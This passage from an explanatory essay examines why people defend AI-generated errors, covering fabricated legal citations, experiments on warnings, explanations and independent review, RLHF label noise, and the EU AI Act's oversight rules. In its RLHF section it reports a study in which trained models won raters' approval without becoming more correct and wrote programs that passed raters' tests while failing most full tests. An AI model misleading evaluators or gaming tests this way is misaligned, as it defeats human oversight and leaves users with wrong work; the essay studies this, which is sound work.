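Guildford defended the claims about Amsterdam more firmly than the claim about the West Ham match. On January 6, an MP said he had a list of 11 disputed statements about Amsterdam, and Guildford said he stood by the earlier evidence. He described the figure of 5,000 officers as a "professional assumption". The West Ham match was easy to disprove from a fixture list and did little to support the ban. The claims about Amsterdam were central to the case for the ban, and they rested partly on a conversation for which the police had not kept their original notes. But the committee traced only some of these claims to Copilot, so Guildford was mostly defending a police decision rather than an AI's answer.

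### Corrections that came quickly

OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased AI model on October 6, 2026, and withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch. This correction was easy to make because a sign error in a proof is hard to dispute and OpenAI still had 719 other manuscripts. Withdrawing the claims about Amsterdam would have been harder for the police, because they would also have had to explain why they had recommended a ban.

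Individual authors have fewer defenses. Scientific American reports that in May 2026, Steven Rosenbaum acknowledged that his book *The Future of Truth* contained more than half a dozen quotations that AI had fabricated or misattributed. This must have been unusually embarrassing because the book is about how AI is changing public discussion. Such quotations are also much harder to defend than a vague error of interpretation, since the person supposedly quoted can deny having said them.

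These two responses do not show that companies or authors are generally more honest than lawyers or police officers. Each involved an error that someone could prove, and neither OpenAI nor Rosenbaum had to answer a judge's questions under threat of suspension.

### Why the cases can't give a rate

The share of lawyers in Charlotin's database who denied their errors may overstate how often people defend AI mistakes, because a judge is more likely to write about a lawyer who denies an error than one who quietly corrects it. Suppose 1,000 lawyers learn that they have filed invented cases, and 900 correct them at once while 100 deny the problem. If 10% of the corrections and 80% of the denials lead to a written decision, the database will contain 90 corrections and 80 denials. Almost half of the recorded lawyers will have denied the error, compared with a tenth of all the lawyers. 404 Media narrowed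 the sample further by choosing cases with a formal explanation, so its 18 lawyers show the kinds of excuses people make but not how common each one is.

Many errors never come to light, so the lawyers who relied on them never have to defend them. The government's lawyers missed the invented cases in *LNU v. Blanche*, and the court might have too if Rounds had not found them. In a Mississippi case that Steptoe describes, both sides had filed invented citations. A Hawaii lawyer who had to pay $100 over a fake case told 404 Media that nearly every lawyer uses AI to some degree and that it becomes a problem only for those who get caught. The Ninth Circuit warned that a real case cited for something that isn't in it may do more damage in the long run than an invented one, because people notice the error only if they read the case closely. It cited 2024 tests in which two legal research tools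 gave false or unsupported answers to 17% and 33% of questions.

What lawyers say in court also depends on the penalties. Suppose that admitting an error leads to a $1,000 fine, while denying it costs nothing if the judge believes the denial and $5,000 if not. Denial is then cheaper on average whenever the chance that the judge will reject it is below 20%. A lawyer who denies an error for this reason may know that it was an error. Apologies can also be calculated, since lawyers know that judges are more lenient with people who seem sorry. People also have a reason to say things in public that they don't believe in private if doing so spares them embarrassment.

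A false denial can therefore be a lie, a mistake or self-deception, and the words are often the same in all three cases. Investigators can sometimes rule out a lie by establishing who knew what on which date, as the MPs did for Guildford. Self-deception is harder to establish because investigators must show that someone had the evidence and sincerely judged it too leniently. In court, the judge is the closest equivalent to the uninvolved person in the comparison test, since the judge looks at the same citation and has nothing to defend. But judges now know from many earlier cases what an AI-invented citation looks like, while the lawyer may be seeing one for the first time, so a judge might find it obvious that AI invented the citation when an honest lawyer does not.

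## Trials of ways to reduce the problem

Researchers have tried many ways to stop people from accepting an AI's wrong answers, but they have rarely tested whether any of these makes people more willing to admit an error later. A measure that helps people avoid wrong answers may do nothing to help them admit errors. Before the analyst sends her note, a reason to doubt the figure helps her get it right. After she has sent it, the same doubt is a threat, and she may argue against it instead of checking the annual report.

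### Having to explain oneself

The effects of accountability, which here means expecting to justify one's judgments to someone else, depend heavily on timing. Lerner and Tetlock's (1999) review, *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, found that accountability makes people think harder only under particular conditions, and that harder thinking doesn't always help.

In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock described the conditions: people must respect the audience, not know its views, and feel no pressure to justify something they have already said or done. If the analyst knows her manager hopes for strong growth, she can please him by leaning toward 12%. If she doesn't know his views, her best preparation is to look for objections herself. But once she has committed to 12%, she will mostly prepare for his questions by thinking of arguments for it.

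Experiments in the 1980s supported each of these predictions. In a 1983 experiment, Tetlock varied the order in which people read the evidence in a criminal case. The order did not sway those who knew from the start that they would have to justify their verdict. Those who found out only after reading the evidence, and those who never had to justify their verdict, gave too much weight to what they had read first.

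Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, tried accountability as a remedy for errors with automated aids. In a later experiment, which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000, students made fewer such errors if they had to answer for their accuracy or their overall performance. However, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, found that making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect on how they performed in a flight simulator. Pilots already answer for the lives of their passengers, so an experimenter's request for an explanation probably adds little. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whether or not the experiment had made them so, double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with.

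These experiments tested whether people follow or overlook an aid's errors, but participants never had to defend an error. The evidence on what people do after an error comes from other kinds of decisions and is less encouraging. Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of a 1985 paper by Tetlock, reports that having to account for past decisions prompts people to rationalize them and escalate their commitment to them. Research on pilots who had narrowly avoided an accident found that those who answered to superiors in an organization were less likely to think about what they could have done differently, and learned less as a result. Lawyers are in the same position when a judge orders them to explain an invented citation, and penalties for denial come even later.

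Accountability seems to help when it is set up in advance, so a manager could tell the analyst beforehand that he will ask how she checked her figures. After an error, he could ask what the figure should be and wait to ask why she used 12% until she has corrected it. No one seems to have tested this with AI errors. A chapter on government analysts in the National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) calls accountability "no panacea" and recommends controlled field trials before agencies rely on it.

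### Warnings

A warning lowers people's initial trust in an AI. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested warnings in three experiments with 616 people in total. Participants played clinicians who diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether a tissue sample had more dark cells or more light ones. An AI suggested a diagnosis for each of 60 samples. It was wrong on all ten samples with 40% dark cells and right on the other 50. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

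In the first experiment, some of the 175 students read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, others read that it was right 80% of the time, and the rest read nothing about its accuracy. Students who read "20% wrong" made fewer errors by following the AI than those who read nothing. The difference was statistically significant only for the last five of the ten misleading samples, because students without a warning followed the AI more often as the experiment went on.

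Vicente and Matute conclude that it is better to stress a system's errors than its accuracy. Their first experiment does not really show this, since the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups did not differ significantly at any point. There were also no significant differences between any of the groups once the AI was gone, when any bias participants had picked up from it would have shown.

The students who read nothing about accuracy followed the AI even though they had a good idea of how often it failed. They later guessed that it had been wrong 22% of the time, close to the true figure of 17%. When a tool's errors are all of one kind, as they were here, its average error rate is a poor guide to when to overrule it. A warning about samples with nearly equal numbers of dark and light cells might have worked better.

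The second experiment used a general warning that AI can be wrong or biased, and people who read it picked up less of the AI's bias. The third added a group that worked without AI. The warning again gave some protection, but people with AI support still made more errors than people without it.

Warnings may work better during a conversation with an AI than beforehand. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), an AI steered people toward a hotel with a lower rating and a higher price. Half of the people who got no warning chose that hotel, compared with 13% of those warned during the conversation. Warnings given beforehand had a weaker effect that could be due to chance. A warning during the conversation with an added step meant to make people stop and think also had a weaker effect that could be due to chance, but it did not differ significantly from the version without that step.

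*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, applies a related idea to diagnosis. It tests nudges, which change how a choice is presented but leave every option open. Like the other trials, it concerns whether people accept an LLM's errors. The physicians diagnosed written cases, so they had not told a patient the diagnosis or started treatment. Even a very successful nudge might therefore not help a doctor reverse a diagnosis she has already acted on.

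Reducing the number of errors that people accept will not necessarily reduce the number they defend. Suppose a group of analysts accepts 60 of 100 wrong answers. They barely looked at 40 of these and would drop them at the first objection. The other 20 convinced them, and they would defend those. A warning that makes the analysts glance at every answer might cut the errors they accept with barely a look from 40 to 10. They would then accept 30 errors instead of 60, but would still defend 20.

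A warning could also make people more or less likely to defend an error. An analyst whose employer has told her that the LLM gets one figure in five wrong can admit an error without much embarrassment, because everyone expected some. But if the warning included an instruction to check every figure and she didn't, admitting the error also means admitting that she ignored the instruction. Financial stakes made people somewhat more accurate in the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, but someone who loses money by admitting an error has a new reason to deny it.

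### Explanations

Designers often add explanations to AI recommendations so that people can judge the reasoning and reject it when it is bad. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 228 evaluators, who made 3,002 screening decisions about 48 early-stage innovations submitted to an MIT competition. One group worked alone, another saw an LLM's recommendation to pass or reject each proposal, and a third saw the recommendation with written reasons.

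Evaluators in the first group made the same choice as the LLM 54% of the time without seeing its recommendation, according to the consulting firm Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*. Agreement was about 75% in both groups that saw the recommendation. The written reasons mainly affected rejections, which evaluators followed especially often. Such a shift can occur without changing overall agreement. If the LLM recommends rejecting 60 proposals and passing 40, evaluators who follow 75% of each type of recommendation will agree with it 75 times and reject 55 proposals. Evaluators who follow 85% of the rejections and 60% of the passes will also agree with it 75 times, but will reject 67 proposals.

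The researchers compared the decisions with those of four human experts. In the 2025 version of the paper, both groups with AI did better than the group without it, and giving reasons brought no further improvement. In the later version, which Wright (2026) describes in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, recommendations alone improved the decisions, but recommendations with reasons did not, because evaluators rejected many more proposals that the experts would have kept. According to the paper, the reasons suppress "productive overrides", in which a person spots a bad recommendation and goes against it. Nobody knows which proposals would have succeeded, so these rejections count as mistakes only because the four experts disagreed with them.

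Other experiments have found less harm, but little sign that explanations help people catch errors:

- Marusich and Kozuch Dhooghe (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, varied how persuasive the explanations were. People were about as accurate with any of them as with a bare prediction.
- In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%. But people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without them, a difference that could easily be chance.
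- Cohen, Kraus and colleagues found that people caught 16.2% of an AI's mistakes when it explained itself and 37.5% when it gave only its estimated chance of being right. According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), a revised version of their paper reports that the differences between the four kinds of support they tested narrowly missed statistical significance.

All of these experiments tested whether people accept errors. Explanations seem likely to do more harm when people have to defend an error, because an explanation supplies arguments for it. If a colleague objects, an evaluator who saw only "reject" has to think of her own reasons and may find that she has none, while one who read three fluent paragraphs of explanation can repeat them. The second evaluator may also have learned less about the proposal, since Kim and colleagues found in an experiment with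 308 people that an explanation made participants less likely to ask the LLM a follow-up question.

Digital Health Insights describes one hopeful result for experts. In an experiment, LLM explanations did not make physicians significantly more accurate, but did make their confidence a better guide to whether they were right. Physicians who are less sure of their wrong diagnoses should give them up more easily, though the experiment did not test this.

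### Showing the evidence

An explanation is still the AI's own account, whereas a source document can contradict the AI. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) studied how people use explanations and source documents. Its 208 participants saw eight claims of the kind fact-checkers investigate. Each claim came with an AI's true-or-false verdict, the AI's degree of certainty, and two documents that participants could open on the same page. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants chose whether to use each verdict or do more research.

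One group also read reasons for the verdict, another read reasons for the AI's certainty or uncertainty, and a third got no reasons. The last column of the table gives the percentage of participants who opened all the documents.

| Explanation | Used correct verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened all documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
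| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

The kind of explanation made no significant difference to how often people used the verdicts, whether the verdicts were right or wrong. But people given explanations were less likely to open all the documents. Across all groups, participants said they based 68% of their decisions on the documents, more than on any other source of information.

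Warren and colleagues argue that access to evidence lets people judge an AI's output well whether or not it comes with an explanation. Their experiment can't confirm this, because it had no comparison group without access to the documents. Even with the documents, people used more than a third of the AI's wrong verdicts. They could also reject a verdict by asking for more research, without saying that it was wrong or working out the right answer. The researchers added this option after early participants, who were asked only whether each claim was true, mostly read the documents and ignored the AI.

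Almost two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any, probably in large part because the documents were convenient to open. In earlier studies where an AI linked to outside websites, people followed the links only 10% to 28% of the time. An LLM that shows the analyst the relevant line of the annual report beside its 12% figure would therefore be more useful than one that links to a 200-page file.

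Showing the evidence is probably the most promising of these measures for someone who is already defending an error, since an analyst will find it hard to argue with an annual report that shows 8%. But it only works if she looks at the report. Participants in the fact-checking experiment had no reason to avoid the documents, whereas people with a stake in the answer sometimes avoid information. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) had people act as lenders who could see an AI's predictions of who would repay. When explanations revealed that the AI penalized women or non-White borrowers, participants were more likely to overrule it. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. This avoidance faded when the explanations were framed as purely financial. An analyst who suspects that her figure is wrong may similarly avoid opening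 the annual report, so a colleague who wants the figure corrected should send her the relevant page.

### An AI that declines to answer

An LLM could also withhold an answer when it is likely to be wrong. People cannot accept or defend an answer they never receive, but they may treat the remaining answers differently. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a series of personal finance decisions. Some participants had an AI that advised them on every decision, and others had one that advised them only on some and told them so.

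People who considered themselves knowledgeable accepted more of the AI's advice when it sometimes gave none, while those who did not tended to accept less. Wolczynski and colleagues explain this by the effort of comparing each recommendation with one's own opinion. Self-described experts who always received advice grew less willing to accept it as the task went on, and occasionally withholding advice slowed this decline. When the AI gives no advice, people who feel lost have to make a hard decision without help.

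The AI's advice was always sound, and the researchers chose at random when it would stay silent. This let them isolate people's reactions to silence, but it means the experiment tested neither the acceptance of errors nor their defense. Whether greater acceptance is good depends on which answers the AI holds back. Suppose that an AI gives 100 answers, of which ten are wrong, and an expert accepts 60% of them, including six errors. Now suppose that it holds back 20 answers and she accepts 70% of the rest:

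if six of the 20 were wrong: 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 accepted errors

if it chose the 20 at random: 8 × 0.7 = 5.6 accepted errors

A good policy for when the LLM should decline to answer cuts accepted errors by more than half, but a useless one hardly reduces them. Such a policy could also make the remaining errors harder to correct, because the analyst can now tell her colleague that the LLM would have declined to answer if it had been unsure. That argument is reasonable if the LLM is good at recognizing its own errors. Otherwise, it gives users another way to defend the LLM's answers without any more reason to believe them. Participants never learned whether the advice was right, so the experiment could not show how people use this argument.

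### Answering before the AI does

People can also write down their own answer before they see the AI's. Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that people working with an AI do worse when it presents its answer and reasons before they have tried the problem. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) describes that finding and reports that participants in its own study noticed something similar. In another 2021 experiment, Buçinca and colleagues found that people overrelied on an AI less when they had to decide first, wait for its answer or ask for it than when they were simply shown its answer with an explanation. However, participants least liked the designs that reduced overreliance the most.

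A recorded answer helps partly because it shows where to check. Suppose that a person is right about 70% of yes-or-no questions and an AI about 90%, and that their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on

0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34, or 34% of the questions.

The AI is wrong in 7 of the 34 cases where it and the person disagree (about 21%) and in 3 of the 66 where they agree (about 5%). By checking only the disagreements, the person would look up about a third of the answers and find 70% of the AI's errors. Someone who sees the AI's answer first may never notice that she would have disagreed.

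People who choose an answer before seeing the AI's still have to check the AI's answer. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, participants chose first but still switched to the AI's answer in about a third of the cases where it differed from theirs and was wrong.

All of this evidence is about accepting errors. The effect of recording an answer first on whether people defend errors probably depends on the answer. If the analyst had worked out 8% herself and then switched to the LLM's 12%, she can easily back down by pointing to her note, and can even say she was right to begin with. If she had also arrived at 12%, the error is hers as well as the LLM's. The pharmacists who judged pill bottles before hearing from an AI were more forgiving of some of its errors when they had made the same ones.

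Writing an answer down can also make a person more attached to it. In 1955, Deutsch and Gerard had people judge the lengths of lines while others in the group gave wrong answers. Those who had first written down their own judgment were less likely to go along with the group. The same attachment helps a person keep a correct answer when an AI is wrong, but it also makes her less likely to give up a wrong answer when a colleague corrects her. A rough private note might therefore be better than a formal entry that the whole team can see, though no experiment has compared the two among people given AI advice.

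### Asking someone else to judge

In the last measure, someone who did not choose the LLM's answer looks at the evidence and decides whether to keep the answer. This takes the decision away from the analyst without trying to change her attitude. Unlike the other measures, this one comes from research on what people do after bad news. In Staw's investment experiment, students put less money into a failing division if someone else had chosen it, though later studies weaken that result.

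In a nine-year study of California banks, Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997) found that banks were more likely to write off bad loans after senior managers had left. The new managers had not approved the loans, so they had less reason to insist that the borrowers would pay. But they also had an incentive to write loans off, because the losses would count against their predecessors and make later results look better. Similarly, a reviewer who wants to show that a colleague's AI tool is useless would be no more neutral than the colleague.

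Adding a second person is not enough if both do the work together. In results Skitka published in 2000, two-person crews missed problems and followed an automated aid's wrong directives as often as people working alone. Training about automation bias did reduce the number of wrong directives that people followed. A crew member who relied on the aid alongside her partner has the same error to explain, so a reviewer needs to be someone who had no part in the choice and comes in after it is made.

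The reviewer also needs to see the evidence itself. If the analyst briefs her with the LLM's arguments for 12%, she will hear only one side and may be convinced by it even though she has no stake in the answer. The analyst would do better to give her the annual report, the colleague's objection and the figure, without telling her who had used the figure or how much work now depends on it.

Even a fair reviewer can be too quick to discard work. In the poker experiments by Doerflinger and colleagues, people tended to give up too early on hands that the computer had started. A reviewer might likewise throw out a sound AI analysis because of one wrong figure. The analyst who made it knows which parts she checked, and she could list them for the reviewer without giving her opinion of the result.

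No one has yet tested this arrangement on people who have submitted an AI's wrong answer. A company with many such notes could test it by randomly sending half of the disputed figures back to their authors and half to someone else, then comparing how many wrong figures each group corrected and how many right ones it dropped.

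## What this means for human oversight of AI

Companies and lawmakers often respond to the risk of AI mistakes by having a person check the output. Human oversight is any arrangement that relies on a person to notice and correct an AI system's mistakes. It rests on four assumptions:

- The reviewer can see the error.
- She judges the output as she would if she had never relied on it.
- She reports the error once she has recognized it.
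- Her report leads to a correction.

A reviewer with no stake in the output can still miss an error. The other three assumptions become doubtful when she has already used the output, or when her report goes to someone who has.

### What reliance could cost

Suppose that an AI produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. A fresh reviewer, who has never used them, catches 80% of the errors and reports them all. A second reviewer has relied on the outputs in her own work. She catches 40% of the errors and reports 80% of those. If every report leads to a correction, the number of errors left is

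fresh reviewer: 50 − 50 × 0.8 = 10

reviewer who relied on the work: 50 − 50 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 34

No one has measured these percentages, so the totals only illustrate how the assumptions combine. If the second reviewer reported everything she caught, 30 errors would remain. So 20 of her 24 extra errors remain because she didn't recognize them, and four because she didn't report them. With these numbers, encouraging staff to speak up would fix the smaller part of the problem.

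The benefit of a fresh reviewer also depends on who handles her reports. Suppose she sends her 40 reports to the person who relied on the outputs, and he accepts 60% of them. He corrects 24 errors and leaves 26, so two-thirds of the benefit is lost.

He may have good reason to reject some reports. If the fresh reviewer also wrongly flags 5% of the 950 correct outputs, about 48 of her 88 reports are false alarms. If the AI improves until only 10 of its 1,000 outputs are wrong, she will report eight real errors and about 50 false ones. He would then be right to reject most of her reports, which would make it harder to tell whether he was rationalizing when he rejected a correct one.

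### Training a model on people's judgments

RLHF is a form of oversight that takes place before the public uses a model. Developers use the annotators' choices, or labels, to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives every answer a score. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the reward model's predicted chance that an annotator prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as likely as possible. Developers then train the LLM to write answers that score highly. The LLM therefore learns to produce what annotators would probably approve, which is the same as a correct answer only if annotators can recognize one.

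Wu, whose annotators mostly failed to report swapped answers, also measured how many wrong labels it takes to damage a reward model's scores. Wu took 160,800 pairs of answers that people had already labeled, reversed between 10% and 50% of the labels, and trained reward models on the result. For a model with 86 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the average gap in score between the preferred answer and the rejected one fell by half when 16.3% of the labels were wrong. For a model with 2 billion parameters, it fell by half when 32.6% were wrong.

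The standard test of a reward model, which measures how often the model scores the preferred answer higher, barely showed the damage from reversed labels. Accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points when 10% of labels were reversed and by only 4.5 points when 30% were.

The formula helps explain why. Suppose that 90% of annotators prefer answer A, and that 20% of all labels are then reversed at random. A will now win

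0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the comparisons.

The reward model needs a gap of about 2.2 between the scores to predict 90%, and only about 1.05 to predict 74%. The gap has shrunk by more than half, but A still has the higher score, so the accuracy test gives the same result.

A signal half as strong isn't necessarily half as useful, because halving every gap would leave the answers in the same order. But reversing 10% of the labels also changed the order, and the smaller model ranked about 11% of the test pairs differently from a model trained on the original labels. Since accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, about 6% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and about 5% from wrong to right. A developer who checked only accuracy would not know that so many judgments had changed.

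These results don't show that real labels are this bad, because in ordinary annotation nobody reverses a label after the annotator has chosen. Wu found that reversing the labels on the closest 30% of pairs nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing those on the clearest 30% left it largely intact. That is worrying, because annotators are least reliable on close pairs. But Wu reversed every label on the close pairs, whereas an annotator who had no idea which answer was better would still be right about half the time.

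Annotators usually have no stake in the answers they compare, so rationalization is a smaller risk with them. The risk is greater when a company trains on ratings from users who have already acted on an answer. Among the Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, those with signs of distorted beliefs received more favorable ratings than average. Labels are also hard to correct in RLHF, because an annotator who changes her mind has no standard way to say so and, as Wu points out, the usual process has no later step for fixing a label.

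### Raters who could not see the error

Even annotators without a stake have to recognize wrong answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that RLHF could make this harder. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then gave people three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program.

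RLHF made raters approve more of the models' work but barely improved its correctness. The table shows how often raters approved wrong answers or programs. The two question-answering rows are for different reward models, one trained on judgments of similar answers and the other on general preferences.

| Task | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
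| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

For two years this result was a leading example of ordinary training teaching a model to mislead people, but later work has weakened the evidence considerably. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the training code and found that it cut the stories off early. In about 86% to 88% of examples, the model being trained did not receive enough of the story to work out the answer. The reward model received none of the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding good but not for being true.

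Chandna and colleagues repeated the general reward model training with a newer LLM and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the LLM no longer earned higher scores without improving at the task. They report that the original paper's first author defended leaving out the full stories by saying that human judges in earlier research had not seen the full text either. But those judges had other aids, and the paper had not mentioned the restriction.

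The rerun covered only one of the three rows in the table and had no human raters. Chandna and colleagues still think that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they dispute how strongly Wen's experiment shows that standard RLHF has this effect.

The "before" column shows a problem for oversight that doesn't depend on what RLHF did. Raters approved more than 40% of the wrong answers about stories, although they had the full text and earned more for correct judgments. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, or somewhat under 4,000 words, which takes about 15 minutes to read at a normal pace, but the raters had only three minutes. They had no earlier choice to defend, so a company that replaced them with other fresh reviewers and kept the time limit would probably get similar results.

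### Code and research that AI writes

Reviewers of AI-written code are similarly short of time. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that "pretty much 100%" of Anthropic's code was AI-generated, according to Boris Cherny, head of its coding tool Claude Code. The headline gave the same figure for OpenAI. Later articles reported lower figures from Anthropic itself, with over 90% in The Decoder and 80% in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

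Cherny said he submitted 27 code changes one day and 22 the next, all written by AI. A colleague who spent 20 minutes reviewing each of the 27 would need nine hours. She could review some lightly, but then she may miss errors before rationalization could affect her judgment.

The person who directs an AI has more of a stake in its errors than a colleague does. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code and found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Someone who chose a mistaken plan therefore has her own decision to defend, but if only the execution was wrong, she can blame Claude and may find the error easier to admit. People with more expertise in the subject also got more work out of Claude per instruction, so those best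 able to spot an error have more to check after each one.

Errors in code are often easier to prove than errors in research. If a program crashes, nobody can argue that it works. But suppose a researcher has spent three months on experiments that build on an AI's analysis, and a colleague says the analysis used the wrong comparison. Reporting the problem would cast doubt on all three months of work, and she can probably think of reasons the comparison was acceptable. Correcting it is also harder than changing a line of code, because she may have to redo every later experiment.

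A researcher who sticks with an AI's analysis may have good grounds for doing so. The Next Web reported that, at difficult points in real research sessions, Claude matched a human researcher's judgment about the next step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. As these systems improve, a company needs someone else to look at the same evidence before it concludes that the researcher is being stubborn.

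### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including some used in education, asylum cases and criminal proceedings. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider, meaning the company that develops the system, to enable reviewers to understand the system's limits, override or reverse its output, and stop it. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of people's tendency to trust such output too readily, which the article calls automation bias.

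In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write that the Act is apparently the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They point out that the Act's article on human oversight asks providers to enable awareness of automation bias, not to reduce it. A provider might conclude that a paragraph in the user manual is enough, but the warnings that Vicente and Matute tested gave people only partial protection. Laux and Ruschemeier argue for a stricter reading because the same article requires oversight to be effective.

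The law also places the explicit duty on the provider, which has less control over some of the causes. The provider designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the organization that uses the system decides how many cases each reviewer handles and how much training they get. Another article requires that organization to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think that article can plausibly be read as including a duty to address the bias too.

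Enforcing either duty would be difficult, because one bad decision rarely proves that a reviewer was biased. Records of many decisions could help. A reviewer who approved 300 applications in an hour spent an average of 12 seconds on each, and an expert could testify that this was too little time to judge them. Such records are less useful against a reviewer who spent 20 minutes on a complaint and found a poor reason to reject it.

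Sometimes even the correct decision is unclear. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss an AI that picks candidates for job interviews. Its provider treats the result as unfair if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of another's. The AI selects three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. The reviewer could reasonably decide that the process was fair anyway, because with so few candidates, selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. But a reviewer who wanted to avoid reopening the process could give the same reason.

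Pushing reviewers to distrust the AI also has drawbacks. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that providers may design systems that encourage people to reject too many correct outputs. In an asylum case, overriding a correct recommendation could harm the applicant as much as accepting a bad one.

Article 14 mainly addresses what happens before a reviewer accepts an output. Suppose an official approves an AI's recommendation to reject an application, and the applicant then sends evidence that the rejection was wrong. The official must have the power to reverse the decision, but Article 14 does not require a different person to consider the evidence.

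It comes closer to requiring independent judgment for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each person misses 20% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% will get past both. More will get past if the same faces confuse both people. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the check disproportionate.

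None of Article 14 applies yet. It was due to take effect for many high-risk systems on August 2, 2026, but a law that entered into force on July 27 postponed it, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets these dates:

| AI system | When Article 14 applies |
|---|---|
| High-risk because of its use, as in education or asylum | December 2, 2027 |
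| High-risk because it is part of a product under EU safety law | August 2, 2028 |
| Already in use before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Already in use and intended for public authorities | By August 2, 2030, even without such a change |

The European Parliament and Council also relaxed a more general duty, so organizations must take measures to support their staff's learning about AI but no longer have to ensure that staff understand it well enough. The delay was partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. Laux and Ruschemeier want those standards to refer to current research on automation bias, and the extra time would let the drafters also cover what reviewers do after an error.

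### Who should do the checking

The 1,000-output example makes fresh reviewers look clearly better, but it assumes that knowing the work is no help in finding errors. An analyst who has used an LLM's figures for a month may know which tables it tends to misread. If she catches 90% of the errors and reports 90% of those, she leaves

50 − 50 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 9.5,

slightly fewer than the fresh reviewer's 10. A company could use both. If a fresh reviewer checked the work after the reviewer who left 34 errors, and caught 80% of what remained, about seven would be left. The real number would probably be higher, because errors that one person misses tend to be hard for others to see as well.

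A second AI could be the fresh reviewer when people don't have time. Anthropic has Claude read proposed code changes before they take effect, and estimates that doing this for every past change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind incidents on claude.ai. An AI reviewer doesn't have to impress a manager or protect a month of work. But if the same model wrote the code, it may repeat its own misunderstanding when it reviews it.

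### Checks that do not depend on judgment

For some work, software can determine whether there is an error. A proof checker is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if each step follows from earlier ones under fixed rules. The result doesn't depend on how much the author has relied on the proof, how well they defend it, or whether anyone is brave enough to report a problem. A sign error like the one that led OpenAI to withdraw three manuscripts would normally make the checker reject the step.

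People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what the author says it means. A valid proof can establish something weaker than the paper's title claims. Reading a short statement is far easier than reading a hundred pages of proof, but it still takes judgment, and an author who badly wants the stronger result may be too lenient in judging whether the statement matches it. A fresh reviewer would be especially useful here, because this step takes little time and the checker can't do it.

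Similar methods can prove that a program has a particular property, such as never reading outside its assigned memory. Most software relies on tests instead, which run the program on chosen inputs and check the results against the expected ones. A failed test is hard to explain away, but people can be falsely reassured when a program passes. In the programming part of their experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. After this training, some of its wrong programs passed all of the three to five tests that raters wrote. One of these programs passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests for its problem. The program the model wrote for the same problem before the training passed 58.3% of the full set, but failed the first test a rater tried.

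Tests that an AI writes for its own code can also repeat the code's mistakes. If an LLM wrongly counts the sale of a building as revenue, it may write a program that reports 12% growth and a test that expects 12%. Someone needs to take the expected result from the annual report instead.

A proof checker can't decide whether an asylum claim is credible or whether an experiment supports its conclusion. But machine checks can handle the parts of these cases that have definite answers, such as the arithmetic or whether a cited court case exists. The reviewer then has more time for the rest and makes fewer errors that they would later have to admit.

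### How far people correct errors anyway

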